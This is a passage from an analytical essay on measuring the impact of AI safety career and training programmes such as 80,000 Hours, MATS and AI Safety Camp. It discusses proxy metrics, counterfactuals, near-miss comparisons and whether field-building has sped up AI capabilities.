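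The drop to 266 is the most informative step because these people did something different. If each had a 30% chance of not doing it without 80,000 Hours, the organisation caused about 80 of the changes. If none of them would have done it otherwise, it caused all 266. The true number should be somewhere in between, provided people can judge what they would have done. Cotra's interviews suggest that people tend to give 80,000 Hours too much credit at first. If they overstated the effect twofold, as she estimated for the top changes in 2018, the range becomes 40 to 133. In the same survey, 59% of respondents said the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) had also influenced their career plans, so another organisation could claim many of the same people.

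Even a change that the organisation definitely caused might only mean that someone has started a two-year degree. The 266 people also worked on a range of problems, so not all of them were in AI safety.

Staff then read the answers and picked out the 19 and the 69, based on how much difference 80,000 Hours seemed to have made and how promising the new career looked. This helps find cases worth investigating, but it doesn't show whether the 19 went on to do anything valuable. Nor were the other 178 criteria-based changes worthless just because a reader found them less striking. To show that any of these people reduced risk, someone would have to identify work they did and find out who used it.

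CEA found a similar pattern when it surveyed 145 members of local groups that it had funded in 2019. It judged that 86 had taken significant action based on a good understanding of effective altruism. It classed 64 of these as weak cases of impact, 19 as moderate and 3 as strong. The strong cases were again about 2% of the starting group, though this may be a coincidence, since each organisation chose its own starting group and set its own criteria for each category.

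### When the measure improves and the outcome gets worse

Doctors have long faced this problem. They often want to know whether a drug saves lives, but they can find out sooner whether it lowers blood pressure or shrinks a tumour. A measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about is called a surrogate endpoint.

In the 1980s, doctors knew that people who had extra, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Some drugs suppressed these beats, and doctors prescribed them widely in the hope of preventing deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs did so. Its researchers first gave patients the drugs to see whether their irregular beats subsided. They then randomly assigned those who responded to keep taking the drug or switch to a placebo, so every patient in this part of the trial was a success by the surrogate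 measure.

Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%). The drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but they also seem to have made some hearts more likely to develop a fatal rhythm. Nobody had cheated or measured the beats badly, but the doctors had assumed that the link between fewer irregular beats and longer life, which held among untreated patients, would also hold when a drug reduced the beats.

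A career count could fail in the same way. People who take jobs in AI safety may do more to reduce the risk than people who don't, but mostly because those who find their own way into the field are unusually determined. An adviser who persuades less determined people to apply would increase the number of jobs taken much more than the amount of useful work done.

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical relationship tends to break down once officials try to use it for control. If a central bank restrains one measure of the money supply because it has moved with inflation, banks have a reason to shift business into forms that the measure leaves out. This is now called Goodhart's law, and people usually apply it to targets of any kind. Unlike the failure of the drugs in CAST, where no one was trying to look good, this kind of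 failure happens because people change their behaviour in response to the target. The tripling target of 2017 gave 80,000 Hours this sort of incentive, since rated-1 changes were the easiest way to gain points.

The optimizer's curse, which makes Hanna likely to overrate whichever job she ranks first, also affects the top plan changes, even if nobody changes their behavior to meet a target. If the errors in the ratings vary as much as the true values do, and both follow a bell curve, then on average the people with the highest ratings are only half as far above the mean as they appear to be. We should therefore expect a careful second look to lower the top ratings. The curse might explain a good part of the twofold gap that Cotra found, and it would also affect the 19 most impressive cases in 2022.

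### What a usable proxy needs

A proxy metric is something measurable used in place of the outcome that matters. The requirements for a good one follow from a short formula. Let Δ*M* be the difference a programme makes to the measure, *b* the benefit that comes with each extra unit, and *s* everything the programme does to the outcome by other routes. Its total effect is then

Δ*Y* = *b* × Δ*M* + *s*

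Suppose an organisation reports 100 career changes. Sixty of these people would have made the same move anyway, so Δ*M* is 40. Each of the other 40 does one extra year of useful work, so *b* is one year. Advising them took 15 years of work from staff and mentors who could have been doing something equally useful, so *s* is −15. The field's net gain is 25 years of work, but a reader couldn't tell from the figure of 100 alone whether the gain was 25 years, 80 years or negative.

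So the organisation first needs to estimate what would have happened without it. Detailed questions are better than a yes-or-no answer, and a comparison group of similar people who didn't get the advice would be better still. It also has to check *b* by following some earlier cases through to their results. In 2017, 69% of 80,000 Hours' new rated-10 changes had earlier been rated 1, so large changes often followed small ones. But those were only about 35 people, or about 2% of the roughly 1,500 changes it had rated 1 by then. Someone who heard only the 69% could easily think that most of the changes rated 1 had moved up that year.

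The value of *b* may fall once staff start to aim at the measure, so the organisation has to keep checking it. In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict standard for surrogates in medicine. The surrogate must capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome, which means that *s* is zero in the formula. A career count will never meet that standard, because advising always takes somebody's time. The practical alternative is to measure the largest side effects separately and subtract them.

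A proxy is also useless for making decisions if it's only available after the money has been spent, or if two raters score the same person 10 and 100. These requirements conflict. Course sign-ups can be counted quickly but are weak evidence of later work, while a safeguard in use is excellent evidence but may take five years to appear. Hanna could use an early measure, such as applications from members who hadn't considered AI safety before they joined, and check two years later whether those applicants had finished any useful work.

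### The defence of weighing several sources

The former head of evaluation at 80,000 Hours has defended its decision not to rely on any single number, arguing that no metric was strong enough to sit at the end of the organisation's funnel as revenue does in a business. Peak years, the closest candidate, lagged by years, took hundreds of hours to calculate and captured only a small fraction of the organisation's impact. The same person might rate the same case differently at different times, and because staff usually did the interviews, interviewees may have told them what they wanted to hear. The case studies were also confidential, so outsiders couldn't check them.

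The organisation therefore weighed six main sources: Coefficient Giving's survey of people in the field, the wider EA Survey, its own user survey, its case studies, data on how people used its services, and opinions about the quality of its work. One year, it had a third party conduct the interviews about its top plan changes. It also took random samples of the criteria-based plan changes to estimate their value.

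Using several sources seems better than treating one number as good enough, and it keeps staff from chasing a single target. It adds less accuracy if the sources make the same mistakes. Averaging six equally good sources with independent errors would reduce the typical error by about 59%, but only by about 24% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. Several of these sources rely on members of the same community reporting what influenced them, and all of those would be too high if people generally give career advice too much credit. Cotra's interviews with a handful of people did more to correct the figures than another large survey with the same question would have.

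Weighing sources by judgement also makes it easier to explain away bad results. If the user survey results are poor, staff can decide that the case studies matter more this year. They could guard against this by writing down beforehand, as Hanna did with her cousin, which result in which source would make them cut a programme.

### What 80,000 Hours measures now

In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) gives no total of plan changes. It reports hours spent on its content, advising calls, users' ratings of those calls, jobs found through its job board and searches for employers. It says it kept the review short because it wasn't raising money, and that this made the review more positive than it would otherwise have been.

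From 2022 to 2024, the hours rose by 30%, to about 579,000, and annual costs rose by 56%, to $10.4 million. This doesn't show that the work became less effective, because an hour of one programme may do much more good than an hour of another. By mid-2025, the hours for that year were already more than double the 2024 total, mostly because of video. People who watch one popular film about AI may be much less likely to change careers than people who listen to the podcast every week, so the hours could double without the number of career changes doubling.

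The organisation's review of its marketing is a good example of looking past such a measure. It had spent $4.8 million on paid marketing over two and a half years, and the results had generally met or exceeded its expectations. In 2025 an internal analysis suggested that the advertisements weren't attracting promising users as cheaply as it wanted, so it cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to about $1 million. It had evidently kept evaluating its impact in private and was prepared to act on an unwelcome finding.

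Its recruitment figures measure the outcome more directly. Since 2023 it had carried out 491 searches for candidates and knew of 24 hires in which its search had made some difference, or about one for every 20 searches. In 2025 it counted 15 cases in which the employer hired someone it hadn't been considering and who hadn't applied by another route. This claim is much narrower than a claim to have changed someone's career, and employers can confirm it.

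80,000 Hours now plans to publish shorter updates every six months (80,000 Hours, *Organisational reviews*). Its update for the second half of 2025 reports a survey of 91 employers that found about 181 new placements from the job board (80,000 Hours, *Half-year update*). At the 45 employers that gave usable answers, about a fifth of top candidates had come through the board. The team also counted 647 "strong new leads", meaning people a hiring manager contacted without having known of them before. A lead may never be hired, and a job advertiser can't take credit for all of someone's later work. In an advertisement for new staff, 80,000 Hours (2026) said that roughly half the people eventually hired for the roles it searched for had never been in its database, so its searches can't have found them.

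Surveying employers avoids some of the flattering answers that users give, but an employer who found a good candidate on the job board might have found her elsewhere or hired someone nearly as good. The survey could ask how the second-choice candidate compared and whether the employer would otherwise have left the post empty. If one of Hanna's members gets a job in AI safety, Hanna can ask the person who hired him the same two questions.

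## Finding out whether training programmes change careers

Hanna can ask about one member, but a large fellowship could ask about hundreds of people. MATS (2026) received about 2,200 applications for its summer 2026 cohort and made about 120 offers. It could look up where its fellows and the strongest applicants it turned away work now, and compare the two groups.

Hardly any programme seems to have published such a comparison. The evaluator who found that none of 17 AI safety training programmes had set its outcome measures in advance also checked how they supported their claims about careers. She used an AI system to search for what each programme had published, then checked every figure against the live page.

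| What the programme publishes | Programmes, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison with rejected applicants or any similar group | 0 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats beside its headline figure | 2 |
| A full cost per outcome | 1 |

Every programme that discussed what would have happened without it relied on asking its own participants. Some of the highest figures appeared only in advertising. LASR Labs, a research programme, reported only in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni were in AI safety or security. The Talos Fellowship, which trains people for policy work, used an appeal for donations to report its figure of 58 of 83 alumni. BlueDot Impact said 25% of its graduates found "impactful roles" within six months, but didn't define such a role or say how many graduates it had counted.

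The audit covers what programmes publish, which is less than they know. ML4Good, which runs short AI safety bootcamps and wasn't among the 17, had already assessed its impact for a funding application. The audit prompted it to publish that assessment, with a response rate, an estimate for people who hadn't replied, a full cost per outcome and a list of caveats. The assessment had no comparison group either, but ML4Good said it would aim to have one for its next cohort. A director of MATS said that Coefficient Giving had carried out several detailed investigations of MATS's impact but never published them. They may be good, but other donors can't check them and applicants can't use them to choose between fellowships.

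### Reading the MATS alumni survey

MATS was among the most open programmes in the audit. In its 2024 alumni survey, 72 of roughly 156 alumni (46%) replied, and 56 of those 72 (78%) worked on AI alignment. The true share among all alumni was 36% if none of those who didn't reply worked on alignment, and 90% if all of them did. People who have left a field are probably less keen to answer its surveys, so the true share is more likely to be below 78% than above.

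The survey's second figure of 78% is the share of alumni who said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. If "possibly" means a 25% chance and "probably" means 75%, MATS would have caused between about 20% of the publications (if everyone in this group answered "possibly") and about 59% (if everyone answered "probably"). MATS could have narrowed this range a good deal by reporting the two answers separately. Another 10% of alumni said that MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months.

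The evaluator thought the most significant result was that 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend. She argued that people this motivated would probably have entered the field anyway, so their careers might reflect how well MATS selects people rather than what it does for them. But the result is also consistent with MATS having a large effect. People might accept no pay because they expect the fellowship to help them a lot, as medical students pay to train because they couldn't otherwise become doctors. The 30% figure is therefore weak evidence about the effect of MATS until someone asks the same people what they would have done if it had turned them down.

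MATS came closer to asking this in an earlier retrospective. Fellows could tick several things they might have done instead, and 50% ticked independent research over the summer, 46% studying on their own and 41% working at a technology company. At least some would evidently have stayed close to the field, though their unsupervised research might not have led to anything.

MATS has newer data, from 123 alumni who answered a survey in the third quarter of 2025. It warns that those who chose to answer were disproportionately engaged and successful, and treats the results as an upper bound. The figures on employers need even more caution, because 94% of the 18 respondents in the most recent cohort are listed as working at AI safety organisations and 100% at the leading AI companies, which looks like a coding error. The answers about how MATS helped are more useful. Alumni most often mentioned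 improved research or technical skill (32 mentions), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21).

A training programme that teaches someone a new skill lets the field do more work, but one that just strengthens their CV may only change which of two equally good candidates gets a job.

MATS now says that 80% of the alumni who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, and that 10% have co-founded active start-ups in the field. Someone who compiled the careers of 647 current and former fellows from nine fellowships also estimated that around 80% were still in AI safety. He worked quickly, without a formal definition of AI safety work, and described the result as a rough indication. His more solid finding was that 139 of the 647 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship, so two programmes can each count the same person as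 a success. He left open what share would have entered the field without a fellowship, and asked for ideas on how to find out.

### Looking participants up

A programme can avoid low response rates by searching for its participants online, as the organisers of a 2022 course did for BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact*. The application forms suggested that 18 of the 342 people they admitted were already working on AI safety. By early 2024, 123 were doing so more or less full time, an increase of 105.

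They then checked the 105 newcomers' applications. Eighty-five had already wanted to work in AI safety, and the other 20 had either planned a different career or not planned one. The organisers believe that most of those 20 wouldn't be in the field without the course, and that it helped the other 85 get there sooner. The course cost about £150,000, which is about £440 per student, £1,400 for each of the 105 newcomers, or £7,500 for each of the 20.

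Sorting people by the plans they had beforehand is better than asking them afterwards, and Hanna is doing the same with her new members. But it doesn't account for other events in those two years, such as the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which might have interested some of the 20 in AI safety. The organisers could also have used the 108 of the 450 applicants who didn't get an offer as a comparison group. If a similar share of the rejected applicants without such plans had moved into AI safety anyway, the course would deserve much less credit for the 20.

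Arb Research surveyed AI Safety Camp participants and also looked up 101 people from three online camps. It found that 21 of the 101 had first published on AI or AI safety after the camp. Excluding those with previous research experience in AI or a related field left eight who had plausibly changed direction. In the survey, four of the 24 respondents said the camp had been pivotal. If it wasn't pivotal for anyone who didn't reply, the proportion falls to four of 249.

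| Measure | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| First publication after the camp | 20.8% |
| Respondents who called the camp pivotal | 16.7% |
| First publication, with no earlier research experience | 7.9% |
| Called the camp pivotal, counting everyone who didn't reply as unaffected | 1.6% |

Arb Research thought the 7.9% most reasonable and based its estimate of 5–10% on it. With a budget of $60,000 to $300,000 for about 100 participants a year, its middle estimates of the cost per new researcher were $12,000 to $30,000. At 1.6%, the same budgets would put the cost at $37,500 to $187,500. Arb Research estimated that a grant for one person to study AI safety for a year averaged $53,000. Compared with that, the camp looks cheap at 5–10% and possibly expensive at 1.6%.

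Narrowing the count from 21 people to eight excludes those who had a head start, but it doesn't show what the eight would have done without the camp. As Arb Research notes, the camp attracts people already interested in AI safety, and some applicants with no research record will publish something whether or not they get in.

### Two things that might have happened anyway

A person who takes a job after a fellowship adds to the field only if she wouldn't have entered it anyway and the employer wouldn't have found someone equally good for the post.

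Suppose a fellowship admits 100 people and also follows the 100 applicants who scored just below its cutoff. These near-miss applicants should resemble the fellows who scored just above it. Eighteen months later, 75 of the fellows and 55 of the near-misses work full time in AI safety. The fellowship would probably advertise the 75, but if the groups are alike, about 55 of its fellows would have entered the field without it, so its effect is about 20 people.

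Now suppose that employers would have filled 60% of those 20 jobs equally well. The fellowship has then added

(75 − 55) × (1 − 0.6) = 8 people

If the programme cost $5 million, it spent about $67,000 for each fellow in the field, $250,000 for each person who wouldn't otherwise have entered it, and $625,000 for each net addition. A donor willing to pay $67,000 per person might not be willing to pay $625,000.

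Eight could be too low, because a candidate who loses a job to one of the fellows may take another post that would have stayed empty. In that case the field still gains someone, but if she leaves the field, it gains no one. The second question therefore depends largely on whether the field is short of candidates or short of jobs. Answering it requires asking employers, whereas the first question can be answered from the programme's own applications.

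### Comparing people on either side of a cutoff

The evaluator proposed a method called regression discontinuity. Researchers have used this kind of design to study grants for young scientists and a programme for start-ups, where panels also scored the applicants and drew a line. For a training programme it would work as follows:

1. Choose the outcome before looking at any data, such as full-time work in AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, and publish the choice.
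2. Take the application scores from a past round and mark the cutoff.
3. Look up the outcome for everyone on both sides, ideally using a person who doesn't know who got in.
4. Draw one line through the results of rejected applicants and another through those of admitted applicants, showing how success rises with the score.
5. Measure the gap between the two lines at the cutoff, which is the estimated effect of admission.

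In its simplest form, the calculation fits

*Y* = *a* + *b* × (*S* − *c*) + *τ* × *D*

Here *Y* is 1 if the applicant works in the field and 0 if not, *S* is the score, *c* is the cutoff, and *D* is 1 for people who got in. The slope *b* is how much the chance of working in the field rises with each point, and *a* is that chance for someone right at the cutoff who didn't get in. The researcher wants to estimate *τ*, the jump in that chance at the cutoff.

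The slope matters because even near-misses are, on average, slightly weaker than fellows. Suppose the fellows in the example scored an average of five points above the cutoff and the near-misses five points below, and each extra point goes with a 0.6 percentage point higher chance of working in the field. The ten-point difference in scores then accounts for six of the 20 percentage points between the two groups. The jump is the remaining 14 percentage points, so admission put 14 people into the field rather than 20. After allowing for jobs that others would have filled, the fellowship added between five and six people.

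The method depends on applicants near the cutoff being nearly interchangeable, and there is reasonable evidence that they are. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares the application data of three cohorts with the ratings that mentors later gave the fellows. The applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the differences in ratings. In the same cohorts, a coding test predicted who got in but not how well they did, so some people missed out because of a test that is a poor guide to research ability. These figures cover only admitted applicants, and the applications would probably have explained more if all applicants had taken part, but this isn't a problem for a near-miss study, which also compares people with similar scores.

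MATS is harder to study because it doesn't have a single cutoff. A combined score decides which applicants reach the final stage, about 600 in the 2026 round. But MATS found that mentors almost never chose people from the bottom of that group, so applicants who just reached the final stage were hardly more likely to become fellows than those who just missed it. The offers depend on roughly 100 mentors, each of whom ranks their own applicants. A researcher could treat each mentor's list as having its own cutoff and compare the last person to get an offer with the first who didn't. About 63 people were on the waiting list in 2026, so two or three rounds would give a useful number of people to compare. MATS already has a record of its alumni's publications, with 584 entries, and would need to collect the same information on the people it turned away.

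### When near-misses aren't a clean comparison

Some rejected applicants apply again. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, about 26% of applicants in the 2026 round had applied before, and mentors ranked them more than twice as often as first-time applicants. Other rejected applicants presumably get into a different fellowship. If 25 of the 100 near-misses in the example attended an equally good programme within the 18 months, the comparison would understate the effect of such programmes. The accepted group would have only 75 more trained people than the near-miss group, so a gap of 20 would imply an effect of 20/0.75, or about 27 per 100. Dropping the 25 from the comparison instead would be a mistake, because people who try again are likely to be the most determined of the near-misses.

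*How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* warns that rejection can also discourage applicants so much that they leave AI safety, and suggests telling near-misses how close they came. If five of the 100 near-misses gave up because they were rejected, 60 would have been in the field without the programme. The gap of 20 would then consist of 15 people whom the fellowship helped and five whom it put off.

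A lottery would remove the doubt about whether the groups were alike in the first place. In Poland, economists studied two programmes that helped women move into technology jobs, choosing participants at random because both had too many applicants. Within four months, mentoring raised the share who found such a job from 29% to 42%, and a much cheaper programme of practice projects raised it from 20% to 29%. Both programmes clearly worked, but a placement rate alone can be misleading. The mentoring programme could truthfully have advertised that 42% of participants found a technology job, although more than two-thirds of those who did would have found one anyway.

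### How many people a study needs

A small study can easily miss a real effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs about

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

people. Because the difference is squared, an effect half as large needs roughly four times as many. Regression discontinuity needs more again, since the researcher has to estimate where each line ends instead of only comparing two averages. If scores are spread evenly on both sides of the cutoff, it needs about four times as many people as a simple comparison.

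| Success rates | People per group, simple comparison | People per group, regression discontinuity |
|---|---|---|
| 75% against 55% | 85 | 340 |
| 42% against 29%, as in Poland | 210 | 840 |
| 75% against 65% | 325 | 1,300 |

A programme with 15 or 30 places can't do this alone, and even MATS would need several rounds for the simple comparison. The evaluator therefore suggests that programmes pool their data. Together, the research fellowships train enough people each year, but they would have to agree on what counts as working in AI safety, and the pooled result would be an average that might hide one excellent programme and several useless ones. For programmes that can't pool their data, the evaluator suggests comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place and accepting some bias.

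ML4Good could gather enough data by itself to detect the difference in the first row. It has described interviewing about 40 people for each bootcamp, admitting about 20, and holding around 12 bootcamps a year. Five bootcamps would therefore give it 100 participants and 100 people it interviewed but didn't admit. A colleague at ML4Good pointed out that it sometimes admits everyone who meets a fixed standard instead of filling a set number of places, but he still expected the 15th and 16th candidates to be very similar.

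Programmes might fear that a study too small to detect an effect would make them look ineffective. Suppose a study with 85 people in each group found 65% of fellows and 60% of near-misses in the field. The data would fit any effect from a decrease of about 10 points to an increase of about 20. An honest report would give that range, which would rule out a 40-point increase from the fellowship. No one can rule that out at present.

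Applicants supplied their details to get a place, so a programme also needs either their fresh consent or a documented legal justification before using past application scores for research. It should remove names before the analysis. New applicants could consent by ticking a box.

### What people who run programmes reply

The director of MATS objected that the programme mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety as fast as possible, whether or not they would have arrived eventually. His example was Jesse Hoogland, who helped start the research organisation Timaeus and thinks its line of research would probably have existed without MATS, but more than a year later. This is a fair criticism of counting how many people work in the field at 18 months. In the invented case, 55 of the fellows would have entered the field anyway. If the fellowship got each of them there eight months sooner,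 it added about 37 years of work that the count misses. But speed is as easy to compare as employment. The evaluator replied that researchers can look up when each fellow and each near-miss started their first job in the field, and see how much sooner the fellows did.

Others said that programmes save employers work by identifying good candidates. This is at least partly right, since employers told MATS that they learn more from having worked with someone, or from a strong recommendation by a colleague they trust, than from credentials, interviews or even publications. But a near-miss study would measure this benefit incorrectly. If an employer picks a fellow over an equally able near-miss because of the fellowship's name, the study would record one more fellow in the field and one fewer near-miss, although the field has gained only the time the employer saved. The evaluator agreed that the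 saving is real and suggested asking hiring managers what they would otherwise have spent on finding the same person.

The most serious objection came from the ML4Good organiser who expects the best three participants to matter more than the other twelve. The organiser pointed out that nobody like those three gets rejected, so a near-miss study never measures what the programme does for them. The evaluator replied that outstanding applicants are the most likely to succeed without help. That is plausible as a general rule, but Marius Hobbhahn's account of founding Apollo Research is a possible exception, and nobody has tested the rule in this field. The evaluator accepted that her method shows the effect only near the cutoff. It could help a funder decide whether a fellowship should take 70 people instead of 60, but it couldn't settle whether the fellowship should exist.

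The objection is weaker if programmes can't tell in advance who the best will be. One senior researcher compared his earlier and later ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers. The average barely changed, but individual ratings typically moved by more than a point on a ten-point scale. He had first rated the two who turned out strongest "somewhat above average" and "below average". If that is typical, some of the strongest future researchers are among the applicants who narrowly miss admission. The ML4Good organiser, however, couldn't recall a participant who was rated in the bottom tenth at admission and finished in the top tenth. This is weak evidence, because with 18 participants in the bottom tenth, there would be a 15% chance that none of them reached the top tenth even if the admission ratings had no predictive value.

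Finally, the director said that the field has only a few years, that MATS's mentors are volunteers who insist on choosing their own fellows, and that a lottery could waste the best mentors' time on weaker people. These are good reasons for MATS not to hold a lottery, but they don't count against looking up people from past rounds, which takes no places or mentors from anyone. Looking up 200 people at 15 minutes each would take about 50 hours. The director also doubted that the results would change much, since funders already have plenty of money for most of the alternatives. But by the evaluator's estimate, at least $70 million has gone into these programmes. If a $100,000 study had a one-in-ten chance of moving $5 million to programmes that do twice as much good, it would be worth about $500,000 on average.

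He seems right that outsiders would find it hard to judge the quality of alumni's research, but they don't need to judge it to find out which alumni have jobs.

### Which jobs would have been filled anyway

The answers to the second question probably vary widely by kind of work. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that because senior researchers are scarce, employers turn away many talented juniors and wait for people who need little supervision. A fellow who needs close guidance to do solid work therefore competes with many similar candidates, and if she gets a job, one of them probably doesn't.

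A fellow who learns to work independently may fill a post that would have stayed empty. It is less clear whether three months is long enough to achieve this. Some employers told MATS that three-month projects are often too short to distinguish independent researchers from those who do well only when closely supervised. The interviewees also expected AI to reduce demand for junior technical work within two to five years. In policy, they were short of people with government experience, which a research fellowship can't easily provide.

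The shortage looks worse outside research. In a joint post announcing a new programme, Kairos and Constellation reported that many organisations get dozens of qualified applicants for a research post, but often five or fewer for jobs such as managing programmes, recruiting or running an office, even when hundreds apply. By their count, only five to ten people a year go from existing programmes into field-building jobs.

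Nobody has measured what share of junior research or organising jobs employers would have filled equally well anyway, but the invented case shows how much it could matter. If the share is 90% for junior research jobs, the fellowship's 20 extra people add only two. Another programme might put five extra people into organising jobs, but if the share for those jobs is only 20%, it adds four.

The evidence for these shortages comes mostly from organisations with a stake in them. MATS trains researchers, and Kairos and Constellation were recruiting for a programme to train organisers. When a reader asked how accurate MATS's predictions from a similar exercise in 2024 had been, the interviewer said he hadn't formally checked, but thought they were broadly right. The way organisations hire may also contribute to the shortage of senior staff. *New talent is coming to AI safety what happens next*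 draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals who were trying hard to get into the field. If many people like them can't get in, training more people won't be enough to fill the senior posts.

Hiring records would be better evidence than interviews. Employers could report how long each post stayed open, whether they had to advertise it again, and who else was on the final shortlist. Managers will also remember their second choice much better in the week of the decision than two years later, when programme staff write their report.

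Kairos and Constellation planned to take 15 to 30 people into their new Generator Residency for three months from June 2026. They set a target before it began, hoping that most residents looking for work would have full-time jobs at impactful organisations within a year of finishing. If they compared 30 residents with 30 applicants who narrowly missed a place, they could reliably detect only a difference of about 34 percentage points or more in the share with such jobs. They could still look up both groups in August 2027, ask each employer about its second choice for the job, and combine the results with those of the next cohort.

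## Counting harms and benefits by the same rule

Even a perfect comparison between fellows and near-misses would measure only what a fellowship adds to AI safety. Some fellows go on to make AI more powerful, and others leave jobs where they were doing a lot of good. A programme has to subtract these losses from its gains, but it can easily count the two by different rules.

### One cutoff for both

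Suppose one member of Hanna's group joins the civil service and drafts a rule that makes AI companies report serious incidents. Another joins one of those companies and helps it train a stronger model a little sooner. Hanna credits her group with the rule, because the group introduced the first member to AI policy. She doesn't blame it for the model, because the second member made his own choices and somebody else would have taken the job. But the first member also made his own choices and had rivals for his job.

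Hanna's accounting is asymmetric because she credits benefits that come through long causal chains but dismisses harms that come through equally long chains as too remote. She should apply the same limits on chain length, probability and time to both. For example, she might count any effect that is within four steps of her group, has at least a 1% chance of happening, and would happen within ten years.

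Leaving out the harms can greatly change the result. Suppose she has 20 members, and each has a 5% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 2% chance of doing 20 units of harm. On average, the group does 10 units of good and 8 of harm, a net gain of 2. If she ignores the harm, she overstates the gain fivefold.

A single cutoff can still favour one side. If Hanna ignored every effect with less than a 3% chance, she would drop all the harm in this example and keep all the good. She should choose the cutoff before she lists the effects, and check whether a lower one would change the answer.

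Some people think that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Hanna can allow for this by giving harms twice the weight, which turns the gain of 2 into a loss of 6. Others can then see and dispute that weight, which they can't do if she leaves the harms out.

### The founding of three AI companies

The largest dispute of this kind concerns the AI companies. In the 2026 discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a commenter said that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were, loosely speaking, results of building up a field concerned with existential risk. The commenter wasn't sure that we should count them, but thought that if we do, capacity-building has probably been strongly net negative so far.

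The claim about the companies' origins has some support. Ben's Bites' *A deep dive into the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI, and Anthropic* summarises a New York Times account in which many of their backers feared advanced AI but wanted the power to shape it. How much difference the movement made is less clear. In another forum discussion, one participant thought OpenAI probably wouldn't exist without people like the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had warned about AI. Another asked what substantial role effective altruists had played in founding DeepMind.

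Much of this influence came from people who wrote about AI before effective altruism took shape, so the answer also depends on who belongs to the movement. In Bergal's survey of career influences, 12 of the 329 respondents named Bostrom's writing. Anyone who counts his writing as a success when it leads a reader into safety research should also count its influence when it leads a reader to start an AI company.

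Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that capacity-building had plausibly, but not obviously, been strongly net negative. He argued that anyone who counts the harms this broadly must count the benefits just as broadly. The movement has a long public record of worrying about AI for altruistic reasons, and it is one of the few places people turn to for help working out what to do about AI. He thought these benefits might outweigh the harm from speeding AI up.

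Bergal wasn't persuaded by the commenter's argument either, for similar reasons. She doubts that AI would have developed much more slowly without the companies. She thinks that without the movement, people would know less about the risks and have less time to prepare usefully.

Whether the movement increased total preparation for dangerous AI depends on how much it shortened the time available and how much it raised the rate of preparation. Suppose it brought dangerous AI forward by three years, so that people have ten years to prepare instead of thirteen. If people would have prepared at a fraction *r* of the present rate without the movement, they would have done the equivalent of 13 × *r* years of preparation at the present rate, compared with 10 with the movement. The movement then increased total preparation if *r* is below 10/13, or about 77%. If it brought AI forward by ten years,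 leaving ten years instead of twenty, *r* has to be below 50%.

So Bergal and Habryka's argument holds only if the acceleration was small or the rest of the world was slow to notice the danger. The commenter's argument requires that other companies would not have filled the gap and that other people would have used the extra years nearly as well. The calculation also leaves out the harm from several ambitious companies racing each other, which could make the same preparation less effective. Nobody in the discussion estimated either number. Habryka seems right about what to include, but the total could still be negative.

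Bergal's other argument is more useful for deciding what to fund now. She expects new programmes to speed up AI much less than earlier ones did, because AI already attracts a lot of money and interest from people who aren't thinking about catastrophic risk. If that makes past harms a poor guide to the future, past benefits may be too. Bergal partly accepts this, since she warns readers not to extrapolate directly from her survey.

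Habryka doubts that one verdict can cover all capacity-building, because he thinks some of it is predictably very good and some predictably very bad. As a rough test, he asks where a programme sends people. He worries about places where the incentives favour building more powerful AI or gaining personal power, and prefers positions where people are mainly rewarded for helping others understand the situation accurately. Hanna could apply this test to a list of her former members' jobs, though not too strictly, because the researchers who found a better way to train Claude worked at Anthropic and needed access to its models.

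### Eight safety jobs for each capabilities job

Another commenter worried that programmes meant to help safety also contribute to capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful. Someone replied with invented numbers. Suppose there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers. If a programme adds 500 people to each group, the totals become 10,500 and 1,500, so the ratio improves from 10:1 to 7:1.

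A lower ratio of capabilities researchers to safety researchers doesn't necessarily mean less risk. Adding the same number of people to two unequal groups always brings the ratio closer to one, whatever the new people do. The ratio would still be 7:1 even if each new capabilities researcher did a hundred times as much harm as each new safety researcher did good.

The ratio does matter under some assumptions. Suppose dangerous AI arrives after 100,000 researcher-years of capabilities work, and only researcher-years spent on safety before then reduce the risk. Without the extra people, AI arrives in ten years, and the field does 10,000 researcher-years of safety work. With them, AI arrives almost six months sooner, but the field does nearly 14,300 researcher-years of safety work, an increase of 43%.

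That is a good trade unless the lost months matter for something else. For example, Illinois passed its audit law in 2026, but the audits don't start until 2028, and hiring more safety researchers wouldn't bring them forward. The new capabilities researchers may also be better than average. If each did as much as ten typical ones, AI would arrive in 6.7 years. The field would then do 10,000 researcher-years of safety work, the same as before, but would have lost more than three years.

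In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 49% of respondents were employed in or interning on safety work, and 1.4% (one person out of 72) on capabilities. MATS described three alumni working on capabilities in its report, but two of them had answered too late to be included in the statistics. One of the three was on Anthropic's pretraining team, and another described the work as start-ups that boost AI safety, so the "capabilities" label is debatable.

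In the discussion of Bergal's essay, someone from MATS gave a newer figure of eight alumni in safety jobs for each one in capabilities. If each safety hire does *b* units of good and each capabilities hire does *h* units of harm, the balance for those nine people is

8 × *b* − *h*

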